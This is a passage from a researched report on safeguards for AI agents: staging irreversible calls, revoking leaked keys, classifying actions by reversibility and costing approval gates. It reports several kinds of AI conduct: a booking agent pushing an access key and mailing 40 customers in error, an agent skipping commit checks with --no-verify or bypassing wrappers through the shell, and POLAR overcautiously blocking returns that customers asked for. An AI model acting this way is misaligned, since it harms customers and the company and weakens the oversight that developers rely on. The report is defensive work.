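| Checkpoint and replay | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 (0%) |

Compensation failed because it begins only after the email has been sent. Checkpoint and replay failed when a tool broke or the task ran out of time, because the replay sent the email again. Every method delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send, so Atomix did not achieve its result by blocking everything.

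For any one of the five causes, a method sent either every wrong email or none. Compensation, for example, failed for four causes, which gives 80%. The same methods would have had different scores with a different choice of causes, so the percentages don't estimate how often each method would fail in practice. The result for Atomix also counts only emails that it had classified before they were sent.

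Two other methods that held the email also sent no wrong ones, so the protection comes from holding the email, not from anything specific to Atomix. The advantage of Atomix is that it needs less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with about 50 and 30 for the others. One of the others asks each service to reserve first and confirm later. In a separate test, the researchers set it up only for databases, and it let every wrong email through.

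The 60% for misclassified emails shows how much Atomix depends on correct labels in the adapter. If a developer labels an email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately. A developer who isn't sure about a tool should therefore label it irreversible, which at worst causes a delay.

Holding emails did not clearly help agents recover from faults. In another test, an agent running GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer service tasks for a simulated shop, and each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. The researchers counted a task as a clean success only if the agent finished it without leaving duplicate or half-finished effects. Atomix achieved this in 57% of tasks and checkpoint-and-replay in 53%, a difference of one task and a statistical tie. The other methods reached at most 7%. A larger test with a 10% fault rate also ended in a tie between Atomix and checkpoint-and-replay, at 59% and 54%.

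Atomix again did better than checkpoint and replay when the task ended with a message that nobody could take back. Four simulated agents changed two shared orders and then sent confirmations. At the 30% fault rate, Atomix completed 65% of the runs without an error, compared with 25% for checkpoint and replay. Three other methods did about as well as Atomix, but each had a drawback, such as making the agents wait for one another.

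Even when Atomix can't reverse an effect, it can report what remains. A company needs this information to know which customers to contact. When the researchers made some compensations fail on purpose, Atomix correctly identified every task with leftover effects. With this reporting switched off, it marked 36 of 600 tasks as clean when they weren't.

### Checking the whole task before release

Holding an email until the task succeeds doesn't ensure that the email is right. Atomix has no built-in way to check whether a change makes sense. In one test, it released all 22 changes that broke a task rule. After the researchers added a check for that rule, it stopped all 22. The agent in the booking system probably finished without an error message, so Atomix alone would have sent all 40 emails.

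*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on checking the agent's work before releasing it. Cordon stages file changes and holds every outgoing call in an "outbox". It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each change or message. Before releasing anything, it checks the complete task against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. If the task fails this check, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels the calls. It can also ask the user to approve an individual call.

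Reviewing a whole task can reveal a problem that no single call shows. For example, an agent may read a log that contains an access key, then post a summary of the log to a team chat. Each step looks routine, but Cordon's record links the chat message to the key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as sandboxes and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers designed both the tasks and Cordon's rules, and adapted the existing defences themselves. Only 18 of the tasks involved sending data out; the other 27 involved changing files.

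Cordon didn't noticeably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. The agent solved 90% of a customer service benchmark with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and solved all the tasks in a set of command-line problems either way. Cordon did add time, mainly from waiting for people. When a user approved everything in the 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

Cordon would have helped with the 40 emails only if someone had written a suitable rule, such as one requiring approval for any message to more than five customers. The developer could then have read one of the emails and cancelled them all.

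Cordon is also designed to avoid sending a call twice. If the system crashes just after sending a payment request, it may not be clear whether the payment went through. Cordon resends the request only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it records the details so that somebody can investigate. This can delay a payment, but a late payment is usually easier to correct than a duplicate.

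### Acting first and checking afterwards

Patil and colleagues take the opposite approach with GoEX, an earlier system that lets the agent act and then asks the user to judge the result. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to read code and predict what it will do, much as you learn more about a cake by tasting it than by checking the recipe.

Reversing sent messages and calls to outside services requires an undo for each action. GoEX keeps a table that pairs calls with the calls that reverse them, such as sending and deleting a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. If the table has no entry, a language model proposes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this offers no guarantee, and aim only for the model to be "wrong at most once". Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and limit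 the agent to those calls.

A reverse call also needs the right inputs, so pairing "send" with "delete" isn't enough. For example, a command to delete Slack messages may take the number of messages as an input. If that number is too high, the undo would delete other people's messages as well.

Where no reverse call exists, GoEX limits what the agent can do. A user can let the agent read email but not send any, or order pizza but not use the bank account. GoEX chooses which credentials to provide by looking for the name of a service in the user's request. This test is crude because a request not to use Slack also contains the word "Slack".

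The three systems treat an outgoing call differently:

| | GoEX | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call with a known reversal | Runs at once | Runs at once | Waits in the outbox |
| A call nobody can reverse | Runs if the agent has access | Waits until the task succeeds | Waits in the outbox |
| Who or what checks it | The user, after seeing the result | Atomix, plus any check the developer adds | Cordon's rules, sometimes with the user's approval |

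GoEX suits actions that are easy to reverse and hard to judge in advance, such as formatting a shared document. Its approach would not have helped much with the 40 emails, because the user would have judged them only after the customers had received them.

Patil and colleagues also suggest that outside services offer a "dry run", as some cloud services already do, which shows the result of a call without carrying it out. With a dry run from the payment service, the developer could have seen the customer's name and the amount before the refund took place.

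### The costs of holding a call

When Atomix holds an agent's call to an outside service, the agent has to continue without the real response. For an email, the agent receives only a notice that the message is queued. That is enough for a confirmation at the end of a task, but not for a question to a supplier whose reply determines the next step. The agent also can't find out in time that an address is wrong, because the email bounces only after the task is over.

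Delaying a reservation is riskier because the hotel may be full by the time the call goes out, so Atomix lets reservations run immediately, even though cancelling them occasionally incurs a fee. Cordon holds every outgoing call, which protects better against unwanted reservations but means the agent has to work without the responses to those calls.

These systems also can't release several held calls as a single unit. If Atomix holds a bank transfer and an email, it has to release one before the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone through. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which calls succeeded. Preventing this would require the outside services to reserve their parts first and then confirm them together, but ordinary email servers and most web services don't support that.

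The order of release therefore matters. If the booking system emails a customer that her refund is on its way and the refund then fails, the email is false. If it issues the refund first and the email fails, she has her money and the company can write to her later. For the same reason, the system could send the first of the 40 emails to a member of staff and hold the rest until that person has read it.

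A held call can also delay other work. If an agent hangs in the middle of a booking, Atomix makes later tasks on the same reservation wait until the first one times out. Urgent messages, such as a warning that a flight leaves early, may go out too late to be useful.

Atomix and Cordon cover only the tools that developers have connected to them. A shell command that contacted the mail server directly would bypass them, so the developer would still need a sandbox that blocks the shell's network access.

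## Leaked credentials and disclosed data

The agent's last mistake in the booking system was to push a file containing an access key to a public repository. The developer can remove the file in seconds, but anyone who has already copied the key still has it. Restoring a backup doesn't help, because a disclosure leaves the company's own files intact and changes what somebody else knows.

The company's remaining options depend on what leaked. A credential, such as a password, key or token, is useful only while a service accepts it. Once the company revokes the credential, the service stops accepting it, so a stranger who still has a copy can't use it.

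A company can revoke a leaked credential, but not leaked personal data or trade secrets. A customer can't change her medical history, and a competitor who has read a pricing formula can go on using it. A leaked credential can also expose such data. If the credential opens the customer database, revoking it stops further reading but doesn't retrieve records already copied.

### Why deleting the key doesn't work

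Deleting the line with a leaked key and committing the change leaves the key in the earlier commit, where `git log -p` displays it. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined public repositories on GitLab and Bitbucket. In 33% of the repositories with working secrets, the developer had overwritten the file but left the key active.

A more thorough developer rewrites the history with `git filter-repo`, so that no commit on any branch contains the file, and force-pushes the result. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the old commits may still be available in three places:

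- in other people's clones and forks (their own copies of the repository)
- in cached pages on GitHub, which anyone with the commit's identifier can open
- in pull requests that refer to those commits

GitHub's support staff can clear the cached pages and pull requests, but only if they decide that replacing the credential wouldn't solve the problem. The developer has to ask the owners of clones and forks to clean up their own copies. A colleague who pulls and then pushes from an old clone can bring the key back. Rewriting the history can also draw attention to the secret, because anyone with an old clone can compare the two histories and find what the developer removed.

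In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov showed that strangers can find, in bulk, commits that developers have tried to delete. GitHub publishes a feed of public activity, which an independent project called GH Archive stores. When a developer moves a branch back and force-pushes, the feed records a push with no new commits and the identifier of the commit the branch used to end on. Brizinov collected these events from 2020 onwards, fetched the "deleted" commits from GitHub and scanned them for keys.

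He found thousands that still worked. One gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used program for managing traffic between the parts of a large application. Istio's maintainers revoked the token after he reported it.

Making the repository private also comes too late. In *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus, a company developing a tool that warns about changed repository settings, reports putting working AWS keys in 75 private repositories and making each one public for between a minute and 12 hours. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, including 38 times after the repository was private again.

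### The order of steps after a leak

The developer should first note which key leaked and which service issued it, because this is harder to establish once the file is gone. The remaining steps are:

1. **Revoke the key.** This makes every copy useless, wherever it is. To check, the developer sends a harmless request with the old key, which the service should refuse. If the request succeeds, the developer may have revoked the wrong key.
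2. **Issue a replacement.** This gets the company's own programs working again. Refused requests from one of those programs usually mean that it still has the old key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that an attack had collected from 6,943 machines and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine, so the developer should expect to miss some. The new key must stay out of the repository.
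3. **Check the access logs.** They can show what somebody did with the key between the push and the revocation. The developer looks for unfamiliar addresses and for new accounts, keys or virtual machines. An intruder may have used the leaked key to create another, which still works after step 1. An empty log is reassuring only if the service records every kind of use and still has the entries for that period.
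4. **Clean the history.** This makes the key, and anything else in the file, harder to find. If a search of a fresh clone finds the key, or the old commit still opens on the website, the cleanup is incomplete.

GitHub says the last step may be unnecessary once the key no longer works. It also has drawbacks, since it changes the identifiers of later commits and can discard colleagues' work.

Doing step 2 first avoids an outage and may be reasonable if the key leaked only to a few colleagues. If the key is public, a short outage is usually less harmful than leaving the key active.

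Even after all four steps, some doubt may remain. One developer interviewed for *Pushed by Accident* (2022), a study of how developers handle secrets, said it was difficult never to be completely certain that nobody had misused the leaked secrets.

Personal data can't be revoked like a leaked credential, so cleaning the repository's history becomes urgent. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tells its developers to rewrite it, ask GitHub to remove the cached pages, and make sure colleagues don't merge the old commits back in. The company may also have to notify the people whose data was disclosed.

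### How many keys leak and how long they work

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It searches for known key formats and uses machine learning to classify passwords and other strings without a fixed format. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from large numbers, and not every string it counts is a working key. But GitHub reported more than 39 million secrets for 2024, while GitGuardian's growth rate implies about 21 million for that year, so the total depends heavily on the method of counting.

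Estimates of how long keys stay valid are more useful, because researchers can test whether a service still accepts a key. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon followed keys from public GitHub repositories for a month. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites, found 1,748 working keys and emailed the owners.

| Study | Keys followed | Share still working |
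|---|---|---|
| Leon | 10,000 leaked on GitHub | 74% after 31 days |
| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 found on websites, after emails to the owners | 74% after 14 days |
| Truffle Security | More than 22,000 on GitLab and Bitbucket | 80.9% after six months |
| GitGuardian | Keys that worked in 2022 | 64% in January 2026 |

The last three studies began with keys that still worked when the researchers found them. Because this excludes keys that owners had already revoked, the studies overstate how long a typical leaked key lasts, but they show that a key that survives the first few days often survives for years. Leon found that most owners who revoked a key did so within three days.

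Many owners delete a leaked key from their website but leave it working. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues emailed them, the number of keys visible on the websites had fallen by 50%, but the number that worked had fallen by only 26%.

GitGuardian also found that public commits naming Claude Code as co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% over 2025, against 1.5% for all public commits. The rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by people alone. These figures aren't quite consistent, since the yearly average is higher than the peak, so the trend is more reliable than the exact ratio.

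The comparison doesn't prove that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. For much of the year its commits were about twice as long, so each one had more text that could contain a secret, and its users may have been building different kinds of projects. The data also end in December 2025, before the current models.

Keys can also leak from the configuration files that connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked. Some official setup guides tell users to put the key directly in the file.

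### Minutes to abuse, hours to revocation

Strangers find leaked keys much faster than most owners revoke them. In the Codatus test, someone first used a key six minutes after a repository became public. An older test, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, recorded an attack after one minute.

Suppose the agent in the booking system pushes the key at 12:00, while the developer is at lunch, and a stranger finds it as quickly as in the Codatus test:

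| Time | Event | Does the key work? |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The agent pushes the file | Yes |
| 12:06 | A stranger's program tests the key | Yes |
| 13:00 | The developer notices and deletes the file | Yes |
| 13:30 | The developer finishes rewriting the history | Yes |
| 13:40 | The developer revokes the key | No |

The stranger can use the key for 94 minutes, including 40 after the developer notices the leak. Revoking it at 13:00 would have cut this to 54 minutes, which may still be too long. In *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover*, Rudgers (2026) describes attackers who found AWS keys in public cloud storage and gained full control of the account in under ten minutes.

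Most early uses are less serious. Of the 139 that Codatus recorded, 134 only checked that the key worked, and five went on to list the account's machines and databases. But the owner can't tell whether a check comes from a researcher or from a thief who will return later.

Only automatic revocation is reliably faster than these programs. Truffle Security set up a script that scanned each push to GitHub and revoked any working GitHub token it found. In a demonstration, this took 12 seconds. Automatic revocation works only with services that let a program revoke keys, and it can stop a production system without warning.

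A developer can't count on the hosting company to be as fast. GitHub reports leaked AWS keys to Amazon, which then removes their most dangerous permissions. In the Codatus test, this took 4.5 to 9 hours. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* describes a separate test on GitLab in which it took 22 seconds, but only after the tester turned on secret detection.

In one of the slower cases, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept passwords and AWS keys in a public repository. The contractor created it in November 2025, and it stayed online until May 2026. A security consultant who tested the AWS keys said they kept working for 48 hours after the repository came down. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

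### Preventing a leak, and what it costs

The surest protection is to keep keys where the agent can't read them. With a credential vault, the agent names the service it wants to call, and a program outside its sandbox adds the key to the request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested one made by their own company, Corvic, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Code in the sandbox could make authenticated requests to GitHub but could not find the key in its settings, files or outgoing requests. All 16 security checks came out as expected, though the researchers did not test some likely routes for a leak, such as a website that redirects the request elsewhere.

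The drawback became clear when the vault's connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in the request's header, but the service expected it in the web address. An agent that held the key could have corrected the request itself, but a person had to change the vault's settings instead. An agent with a vault can use only the services that somebody has connected and can do little about sign-in problems. The vault also doesn't limit what the key allows, so an agent that follows a planted instruction can still delete data if the key permits it.

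Narrow credentials limit that damage. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) cites a leaked key for Amazon's file storage that could also start virtual machines. An attacker used it to start 140 of them, running up a $6,000 bill overnight. A key restricted to storage would have prevented this, just as a token restricted to web addresses would have protected PocketOS's database. The 119 GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found gave access to 9,720 repositories, and a single broad token accounted for 3,496 of them.

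A short-lived credential, which might expire after an hour, protects the company even if nobody notices the leak. Somebody who finds it within six minutes can still use it, so it needs narrow permissions too. However, a long job may fail when its credential expires, and the agent has to stop and ask whenever a task needs a permission that nobody foresaw. HashiCorp's *Manage leaked secrets* warns that teams start putting passwords in their code if getting access takes too long. This warning also applies to vaults, including the one HashiCorp sells.

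If a key has to stay on the agent's machine, the developer should restrict both what the agent can read and what it can send. A check on outgoing text can miss a key that the agent has encoded or split up. Once the agent has read the key, copies may remain in its conversation, logs and long-term notes. The developer can block access to `.env` files, the most common source of working keys in Brizinov's scan, but the rule has to cover shell commands too.

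Without real credentials and customer data, the agent can't run the application with its real settings or deploy it, although test keys and invented customer data allow most ordinary development. Blocking network access as well prevents the agent from installing packages or reading online documentation. Trade secrets are harder to withhold because the secret may be the source code the agent has to edit. The developer can then control only where the agent sends the code.

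A scan before the push is the last chance to keep the key from leaking. A program on the developer's machine can check each commit for keys, and GitHub's push protection rejects a push if it recognises one. The agent can skip the local check with git's `--no-verify` option, so the check on GitHub matters more. The agent's account should not have permission to turn that check off. The CISA contractor had disabled GitHub's protection.

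Scanning adds little work for the agent, except when a false alarm blocks a push until someone reviews it. False alarms can be common. Demir and colleagues' scanner flagged about two million strings to find 1,748 working keys, mainly because its pattern for GitHub tokens also matched ordinary identifiers. Scanners also miss keys, and GitGuardian reports that keys from new AI companies often get past push protection. Of the keys that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript files, 62% were in files generated by build tools, so a company also needs to scan the finished website before publishing it.

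A scanner that searches for keys won't recognise a customer list or a pricing formula. A person therefore has to read the agent's changes before the agent pushes them to a public repository.

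## Deciding which actions to leave to undo and which to stop beforehand

The developer of the booking system could have chosen a safeguard for each of the six actions before the session began. Having the agent ask before every action would have slowed it down, and relying on undo alone would have left the emails and the access key unprotected. The right choice depends on the set-up as well as the action. For example, deleting a file is serious unless the folder has a recent backup.

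### A procedure for choosing

1. **List the actions the agent can take.** Start from its tools, permissions and credentials, because the task describes only what the agent should do. A shell counts as every command the sandbox allows, and a token counts as everything the service accepts from it. PocketOS lost its database through a token that it thought could only manage web addresses.
2. **Find out who holds each effect.** It may be on the developer's own machine, with a hosting company, or with customers and strangers. One action can have several effects, and the worst of them should decide the safeguard.
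3. **Look for a surviving copy or an inverse.** A copy counts only if the agent can't delete it and somebody has restored from it at least once. An inverse counts only if the developer will have the details it needs, such as the reference number of a payment.
4. **Estimate how soon somebody would notice the harm.** Compare this with how soon an outsider might act on the effect and how long the copy will last.
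5. **Choose undo, staging, approval or prohibition.**

Undo is suitable when the developer controls every effect, has a working copy and would notice the harm before anyone relied on the result. Staging suits changes and messages that can wait until the agent has finished. Approval suits actions whose results the agent needs straight away, if the reviewer can judge the request from what the prompt shows. If the task doesn't need the action, or nobody could judge it in time, the developer should prohibit it by removing the credential or the access. A prohibition should hold even if it stops the agent from finishing the task, just as `dont-disturb` takes priority over the goal, while `restore` comes second to it.

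When in doubt, the developer should treat an action as irreversible, as the mislabelled emails in the tests of Atomix showed.

Many systems have no rollback to rely on in step 3. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, about 6%, provided any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 restore only the agent's own memory or cancel a half-finished task, so even fewer can reverse an outside effect such as a payment. The works are mostly research and were selected to map the field, so the 6% doesn't apply to commercial products.

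Ding and colleagues also explain why a developer can't easily add rollback afterwards. To reverse a decision based on bad information, someone has to know which actions followed from it, and the agent must have recorded that link when it acted.

### Three published ways to classify actions

Zhai and colleagues have a fourth class besides reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. They call it "idempotent" and use it for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. From these classes they calculate a reversibility ratio for a task:

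ρ = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of all tools)

An agent with a file reader, a file editor, a booking tool and an email tool has a ratio ρ of 2/4, or 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that if such an agent takes n actions, it should be expected to take at least (1 − ρ)n that it can't undo for free. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. With these four tools, an agent that edits files 99 times and sends one email has the same ratio as one that only sends emails, so a developer should count likely calls instead of tools.

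The classes can be used to decide how far back an agent should go when a user changes the request halfway through. Suppose an agent has drawn up a budget, booked an indoor dinner and written the invitations when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. The agent returns to the point just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It cancels the booking and discards the invitations but keeps the budget.

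In 144 simulated runs per method, selective undo threw away an average of 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. A language model rated the results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a statistical tie. However, selective undo processed about 17% more text, including the text used for rating. The tools were simulated and labelled from the start, so the test shows how much work selective undo can save when every label is right. It did not measure how much harm was prevented.

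POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, gives each action a score from 0 to 1 before the agent takes it. An expert first describes how each tool's effect could be reversed:

| Description of the tool | Score of one undo step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| It is reversible within a stated limit | w if the limit holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w(1 − l) |
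| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the expert's confidence in the description and l is the share lost in compensation. An undo sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If one step scores 0.95 and another has w = 0.9 and l = 0.2, the second step scores 0.72, and so does the sequence. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80, so it would block this one.

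Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18, but the two that had done best without POLAR scored lower with it. In the shop, five of the six models scored lower, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers may well have asked for.

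Even the airline gains may have little to do with the scoring. When the researchers removed all but the first row of descriptions, POLAR refused almost every change because no airline tool had an exact inverse. The model they tested this way still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The cut-off of 0.80 also matters a lot. Whenever POLAR had any undo to consider for an airline decision, at least one scored 0.50 or higher, but one reached 0.80 in only 36.6% of those decisions.

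The shop results show why a developer can't decide which actions to stop beforehand based on reversibility alone. Returning a parcel has an outside effect whether or not the customer wanted the return. The developer also needs to know how likely the action is to be wrong and how bad a mistake would be.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) divides actions by where they take effect. The system first checks every action. Before an action that passes overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, the system saves a copy that the agent can't alter. By default, it keeps up to 100 copies for 30 days. For irreversible actions on outside systems, Fokou recommends a fixed rule requiring a person's approval. If nobody answers a request within five minutes, the system refuses it.

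Fokou tested the system by sending it tool calls directly, as though an attacker had taken over the agent. With the default settings, it blocked 277 of 280 harmful calls and none of 50 harmless ones. The strictest settings blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 of the 50 harmless ones. He had added rules after earlier tests revealed gaps, so the system might do worse against new attacks. The figures cover only blocking, and he reports no test of restoring the saved copies, which undo depends on.

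The three classifications can lead to different decisions about the same action:

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fokou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a file | Reversible, if the old version exists | Allow if an expert has listed a reliable inverse | Check it, save a copy, then carry it out |
| Email a customer | Compensable | Block | Ask a person |
| Read a password file | Idempotent, so nothing to undo | No check, because nothing changes | Refuse if the file is on a list |

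The last row matters most for security. Reading a password changes no file, but the agent could later disclose it. A classification based only on changes to files and records therefore needs a separate rule for secrets.

### How often an agent would have to ask

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls from agents built by Anthropic's customers and judged 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 tool calls would contain four irreversible ones on average. Asking a person to approve those four is far less of a burden than asking them to approve all 500.

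Waghmare and Sufi classed more than half of the tools that change anything as irreversible. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's figure, which is based on calls rather than tools, because agents call file readers and editors far more often than payment tools.

The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Claude had to judge each call from its context, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. For example, Claude may not have known whether a deleted file had a backup. Some of the calls were probably simulations or security tests. Nearly half came from software engineering, whereas an agent that answers customers' letters could end almost every task with an irreversible action.

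Australia's cyber security centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). According to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026), the agencies recommend human approval for irreversible operations such as financial transactions, data deletion and infrastructure changes. They also recommend keeping an inventory of all agents and their credentials, and giving each agent only the tools and data it needs.

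Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in light rules, argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Its evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code let all actions run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Interrupting can stop a long series of bad edits, but not an email that has already been sent. Anthropic's position is compatible with requiring approval only for irreversible actions.

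Broad categories such as "data deletion" are easy to apply, but they don't distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting a customer database, whereas comparing the consequences does.

### When a gate pays for itself

A gate here means any check before an action takes effect. To decide whether it is worth having, the developer first estimates the cost of a harmful action if nothing stops it:

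H = (1 − r)L + rR + D

Here r is the chance that recovery works, L is the loss if it fails, and R is the cost of recovering if it succeeds. D is the damage done before recovery, such as lost sales during an outage, which the company bears whether or not recovery works.

Let p be the chance that the action is harmful. Without a gate, the expected cost per action is pH. With a gate that costs g per action and catches a share c of the harmful ones, it is g + (1 − c)pH. The gate pays if the second amount is smaller than the first:

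g + (1 − c)pH < pH, which simplifies to g < cpH

The following figures are invented. In both cases the gate catches 80% of harmful actions and costs $1 per action.

| | File edit | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, p | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chance that recovery works, r | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Loss if recovery fails, L | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of recovery, R | $5 | $5,000 |
| Damage before recovery, D | $10 | $10,000 |
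| Expected cost of a harmful action, H | $34.95 | $112,500 |
| Expected saving from the gate, cpH | $0.56 | $900 |

With a gate on the file edit, the developer would spend $1 to save 56 cents, so undo is enough. For the database deletion, the gate saves $900 for every dollar spent.

If the file being edited has no copy, r falls to 0, H rises to $2,010, and the gate saves about $32 per edit. But making a copy first would save about $39.50 per edit and usually costs less than a cent, so the developer should do that before considering a gate.

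The database needs a gate even with a better backup. If recovery always worked, each mistaken deletion would still cost $15,000 in repairs and downtime, and the gate would still save $120 per deletion.

Staging lowers g. Suppose the agent makes 40 edits and the developer spends $10 worth of time reading them all in one diff. That comes to 25 cents per edit. If the reading catches 80% of mistakes, it saves 56 cents per edit. Reading all the edits at the end can therefore be worthwhile even when a prompt for each edit isn't.

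On the same figures, prohibition can be better than approval. Even with the gate in place, each database deletion has an expected cost of $1 + 0.2 × $1,125, or $226, because the gate misses a fifth of the harmful ones. If the agent saves a person only ten minutes by doing the deletion, the company should take away its permission and have a careful person do the deletion instead.

The cost g includes work lost to false alarms as well as the reviewer's time. If a gate blocks 36% of harmless actions, as Parallax did on its strictest settings, and each wrongly blocked action costs $3 in lost work, false alarms add about $1 per action.

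### Where the rule breaks down

The developer rarely knows p, but can calculate how large it must be for the gate to be worthwhile, which is g/(cH). This threshold is about one in 28 for the file edit and one in 90,000 for the database deletion. Few developers would claim that an agent with access to production deletes the wrong database less often than that.

A record of 300 deletions without a mistake can't show that the error rate is below one in 90,000 either, because a standard statistical estimate still allows a true rate of up to about 1%. The company would need about 270,000 deletions without a mistake to show that. Past error rates are also of little use in predicting attacks, because attackers look for whichever action has no gate.

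Very large, rare losses cause a different problem. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a permanent loss of $500,000. The gate would save 40 cents on average, so under the rule it isn't worth $1. A large company could accept that risk, but a small one with $300,000 in the bank might not survive the loss. Such a company should put a gate on any action that could ruin it, however unlikely the harm. It also has to count harm to other people, such as a customer whose medical records leak, even if it never pays for that harm.

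The rule also treats c as fixed, although people catch less as they see more prompts. Suppose the agent asks about 200 file edits and then one database deletion, with the costs in the table, and c falls from 17% to 5% over that time, as it did among Anthropic's paid testers. The 200 file-edit prompts cost $200 and prevent less than $24 of expected harm. They also make the deletion prompt less effective, which adds $135 to the deletion's expected cost.

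### Speed, foresight and looser permissions

Undo lets the agent work without interruption and can reverse mistakes nobody foresaw. In the file edit example, the developer only needs to know that a good copy exists, not what might go wrong.

A reliable undo may encourage people to grant permissions they would otherwise withhold. A developer who trusts the rewind button might switch off all prompts to save $200 on 200 edits. If the same setting also removes the prompt before one database deletion, the expected loss rises by $900. The growth in automatic approval that Anthropic measured doesn't show that undo has this effect, since users may have come to trust the agent or adjusted the settings to their taste. The developer can avoid the added risk by setting permissions separately for each kind of action.

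Prevention has a similar weakness. Fokou compares strict gates to the overzealous antivirus programs that users once turned off because they blocked ordinary work. A narrow gate that stays on can protect better than a broad one that users turn off. Irreversible effects still require some gate, though, and the developer has to accept a few false alarms.

### The six actions in the booking system

For the booking system, the procedure gives these results:

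| Action | Who holds the effect | Copy or inverse | When somebody would notice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit tracked source files | The developer | Git commit | At the tests or the diff | Undo |
| Delete the ignored configuration file | The developer | None, unless somebody makes a copy first | At the next restart | Copy first, then undo; or staging |
| Change production records | The hosting company | Backup and log, but new bookings arrive meanwhile | Perhaps hours later, from customers | Prohibit direct changes; a person runs the agent's script |
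| Issue a refund | The payment service and the customer's bank | Compensation, if the customer agrees | When somebody checks the accounts | Approval |
| Email 40 customers | The customers | None; a correction can follow | When a customer replies | Staging, with approval before release |
| Push a file with an access key | Anyone who copies it | Revocation, which doesn't undo earlier use | Often after a stranger has found it | Prohibition: keep the key from the agent and block pushes that contain keys |

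The refund is the closest decision. Suppose a refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, the company gets the money back half the time at a cost of $10, and each mistake costs another $5 in staff time. For an $80 refund, H is $50 and a gate saves 80 cents, slightly less than the $1 it costs. For a $2,000 refund, it saves about $16. On cost alone, the company could let the agent issue small refunds without approval, with a daily limit to cap the losses from a repeated mistake. A company that follows the agencies' advice on financial transactions would also have a person approve the $80 refund.

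The decision is easier for the emails, because one approval can cover all 40. The reviewer reads the text and the recipient list once, which costs a few cents per email, and the customers lose nothing if the messages go out an hour later.
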